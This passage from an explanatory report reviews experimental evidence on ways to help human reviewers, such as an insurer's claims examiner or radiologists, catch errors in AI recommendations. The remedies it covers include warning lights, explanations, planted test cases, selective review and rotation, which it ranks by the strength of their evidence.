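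Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, their scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. The overall score can't show whether the warnings also made physicians distrust some good recommendations.

The nudge that Qazi and colleagues tested combined two different remedies. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could only shift the criterion. The light gave physicians independent information by showing which recommendations other models rated as doubtful. The trial tested both together, but the light seems more likely to have caused the improvement, because general warnings helped Skitka's students so little.

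The main uncertainty is how independent the light is. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the recommendations. The researchers had also inserted the errors by hand, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a misleading case causes an AI to make a mistake of its own, other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A trial using errors that ChatGPT made on its own would show how often that happens.

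If the light works on natural errors, an employer could also use it to send red cases to a more senior reviewer, or to withhold the recommendation in those cases and ask the physician to work from the evidence. Wickens and Clegg's experiment, in which missing advice did less harm than wrong advice, gives some support for withholding the recommendation.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help reviewers check the AI's answers. They work only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones and reviewers have time to notice the difference.

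*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

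| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points* | +2.5 points* | +12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

*Not significantly different from zero. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

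Physicians accepted wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses than when it used any other format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything that isn't on it. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4's first answer was wrong for only four to seven of the 20 patients, depending on the format. A few unusually misleading scans could also have affected one format more than another.

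Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the AI's errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a bare diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The AI was also more accurate when it gave reasoning, which would help even a radiologist who never read the reasoning. Among patients for whom all three versions of the AI were right or all three were wrong, radiologists' accuracy was 90% with a bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. It did still have an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The AI alone did better than every group of radiologists, so none of the formats made review better than full automation.

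Explanations can raise acceptance of wrong answers when they sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. They can also fail when people don't use the clues they contain. In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from failing to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a person could have found the missing one by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, people picked the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases. The experiment didn't test suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation.

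"The policy lapsed on 1 March and the patient entered hospital on 3 March" is a useful explanation for the examiner because she can check both dates. "The treatment was not medically necessary in view of the overall clinical picture" is much less useful because it could accompany almost any refusal. Long explanations also leave her less time for checking. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare diagnoses. At 240 words a minute, reading 189 words would take 47 of the examiner's 58 seconds and leave her 11 to check the explanation against the file.

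### Planted test cases

Airports use software called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners alert. It occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was artificial and inspects the bag again without the added image. If she passes the bag, she sees a message identifying what she missed. The software records both detections and misses.

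Planted threats give screeners a reason to keep paying attention. They also affect the screeners' criterion, which is how readily they report a target, because people are more likely to call an image empty when targets are rare, and planted threats make targets more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested this effect in the laboratory in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. Several other attempts to correct people's criterion failed, but after short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback, people kept a better criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

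Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found, using their simulated life-support system, that people who had experienced failures of the diagnostic aid during training later checked more of the readings they needed before accepting its advice. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and the experiment had only 24 participants.

Planted errors would not necessarily improve the insurer's decisions. Suppose its system errs on 1% of claims, and the insurer adds 53 planted errors to every 1,000 real claims, so that 6% of the decisions the examiner sees are wrong. If her d′ is 2.1 and she moves from the ideal criterion for a 1% error rate to the ideal one for 6%, she will catch about 41% of the real errors instead of 14%. But she will also wrongly override about nine correct decisions per 1,000 real claims instead of fewer than one, so the total number decided wrongly will rise from about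 9 to 15. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong override. Missing a bomb obviously does that much more harm than a false alarm, but missing an error in a physiotherapy claim may not.

The insurer could also use planted cases to measure the examiner's catch rate. It could take old claims whose right outcome it has established, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix ten into her 500 claims each day. After 20 working days she would have seen 200. If she caught 120, her estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. To find 200 real errors at a 1% error rate, the insurer would have to recheck about 20,000 claims.

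The insurer should also plant old claims with correct recommendations, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overrides the system. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, including those that are hard to spot. If the planted claims have outdated forms or familiar names, the reviewer may learn to recognise them. The insurer also needs a reliable way to remove planted claims before letters go out, because otherwise it will refuse real people's claims as part of a test.

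### Changing the flow of work

Selective review directs reviewers' attention to chosen cases. Calculations show that this can make a harmful reviewer useful. The best test of any remedy covered here is the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which only the riskiest mammograms got a second reading.

The same idea can be used to decide when to show a person the AI's advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants saw the AI's recommendation only when a second program estimated that the AI was more likely than they were to be right. This improved the joint performance of the participants and the AI.

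Reviewers may prefer to check only some of an AI's decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks, but some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Reviewers who choose which cases to check may therefore skip the hardest ones. These design workshops did not measure whether any approach caught more errors.

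Graded alarms replace a simple alarm with several levels of urgency, to help a busy person decide what to look at first. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) had people respond to alerts while doing another task, and those with graded alarms did better on both tasks than those with simple alarms. But in Wickens and Colcombe's study, student pilots responded more slowly with an extra alarm level when steering was hard, so the benefit is not reliable at high workloads, when a reviewer most needs it.

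Another way to restore attention is to give some of the work back to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used a flight simulator in which a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed faults. After 40 minutes, participants were catching few of the faults it missed. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the computer took over again. They went on to catch significantly more of its failures than people who had used the automation throughout. The insurer could have its examiner decide a few claims a day without a recommendation. It would also learn how accurate she is alone, which most organisations don't know.

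Rotation means moving people to other work before their attention declines. Mackworth tested it in his wartime research on radar watches. When people alternated half an hour of watching the pointer with half an hour of rest, their detection did not fall as it did over two hours without a break. This supports rotation for people who watch a system run, but it is weaker evidence for rotating an examiner who decides one claim after another. Rotation also does not give the examiner more time for each claim.

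Accountability is also meant to increase attention, and its effect depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance in a flight simulator. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. An employer that holds examiners accountable for the number of claims they close should not expect this benefit. To hold them accountable for accuracy, it needs to know which of their decisions are right, and planted cases would provide some of that information. If it counts only missed errors, examiners can protect themselves by overruling the AI more often.

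Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the best form of AI assistance changes when people are short of time. Participants solved puzzles in which they used sets of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. They received no AI help, a recommendation before deciding, a recommendation after giving a first answer, or a random mixture. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with a countdown for each puzzle and some without. With the countdown, people who saw the recommendation before deciding were quicker than those in the other conditions but also followed more wrong advice. This difference did not appear without the countdown.

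People also differed in how readily they followed wrong advice, and their behaviour in the first half of a session predicted their behaviour in the second. Swaroop and colleagues found that, among people who received a mixture of assistance, only those less prone to follow wrong advice were more accurate than both the AI alone and people working without it. They suggest slowing down people who are more prone to follow wrong advice by showing them the AI's answer only after they give their own, while letting others save time with an immediate recommendation. They explored this in data they had already collected and did not test a system that adapts to each person.

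In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a countdown. After working under time pressure, they behaved much the same once it was removed. An examiner who learns to skim during a busy month may keep skimming when the queue shortens, although 20 minutes of puzzles can't show how long such a habit lasts.

### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve final decisions. A remedy can rank low because few people have tested it or because the tests gave conflicting results.

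| Remedy | Main target | Best evidence | Realistic workload? | Realistic error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective review | Attention | Large randomised trial in breast screening | Yes | Yes |
| Planted test cases | Attention and criterion | Laboratory experiments; routine use in airports | Not in the experiments | Yes, for rare targets |
| Ratings from other AI models | Independent information | One randomised trial with physicians | No, about 12 minutes a case | No, half the advice was wrong |
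| Periodic manual work | Attention | One flight-simulator experiment | Several tasks at once, for short sessions | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Attention | One flight-simulator experiment | Several tasks at once, for short sessions | No |
| Graded alarms | Attention | Laboratory experiments with mixed results | Several tasks at once, for short sessions | No |
| Step-by-step explanations | Independent information | One randomised experiment with radiologists, open to other explanations | No | No, 20–35% of the AI's answers were wrong |
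| Judging first | Independent information | Three experiments with conflicting results | No | Only in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used the AI's own errors |
| Rotation | Attention | Experiments on continuous watching | For watching, not for case review | Yes, for rare signals |
| Adapting assistance to time pressure | Attention | Exploratory analysis of puzzle experiments | Short sessions with a countdown | No |

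Selective review ranks first, although the screening trial also gave radiologists the software's scores and marks, which may explain some of the benefit. Judging first was tested more than most of the others, but it ranks low because it reduced acceptance of wrong advice in one experiment, didn't help in another, and may have worsened physicians' most important decisions in a third. It might still work where reviewers are better than the system and know they are.

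An insurer could fill some of the gaps by randomly assigning its examiners to work with or without a remedy and planting the same cases in both groups. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, it would need about 95 planted errors in each group, and somewhat more if examiners differ greatly in ability. It would also need to plant many more right decisions than wrong ones, so that it could detect a small rise in false overrides. If 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong, a rise of one percentage point in the false override rate would add more errors than that improvement in the catch rate would remove.
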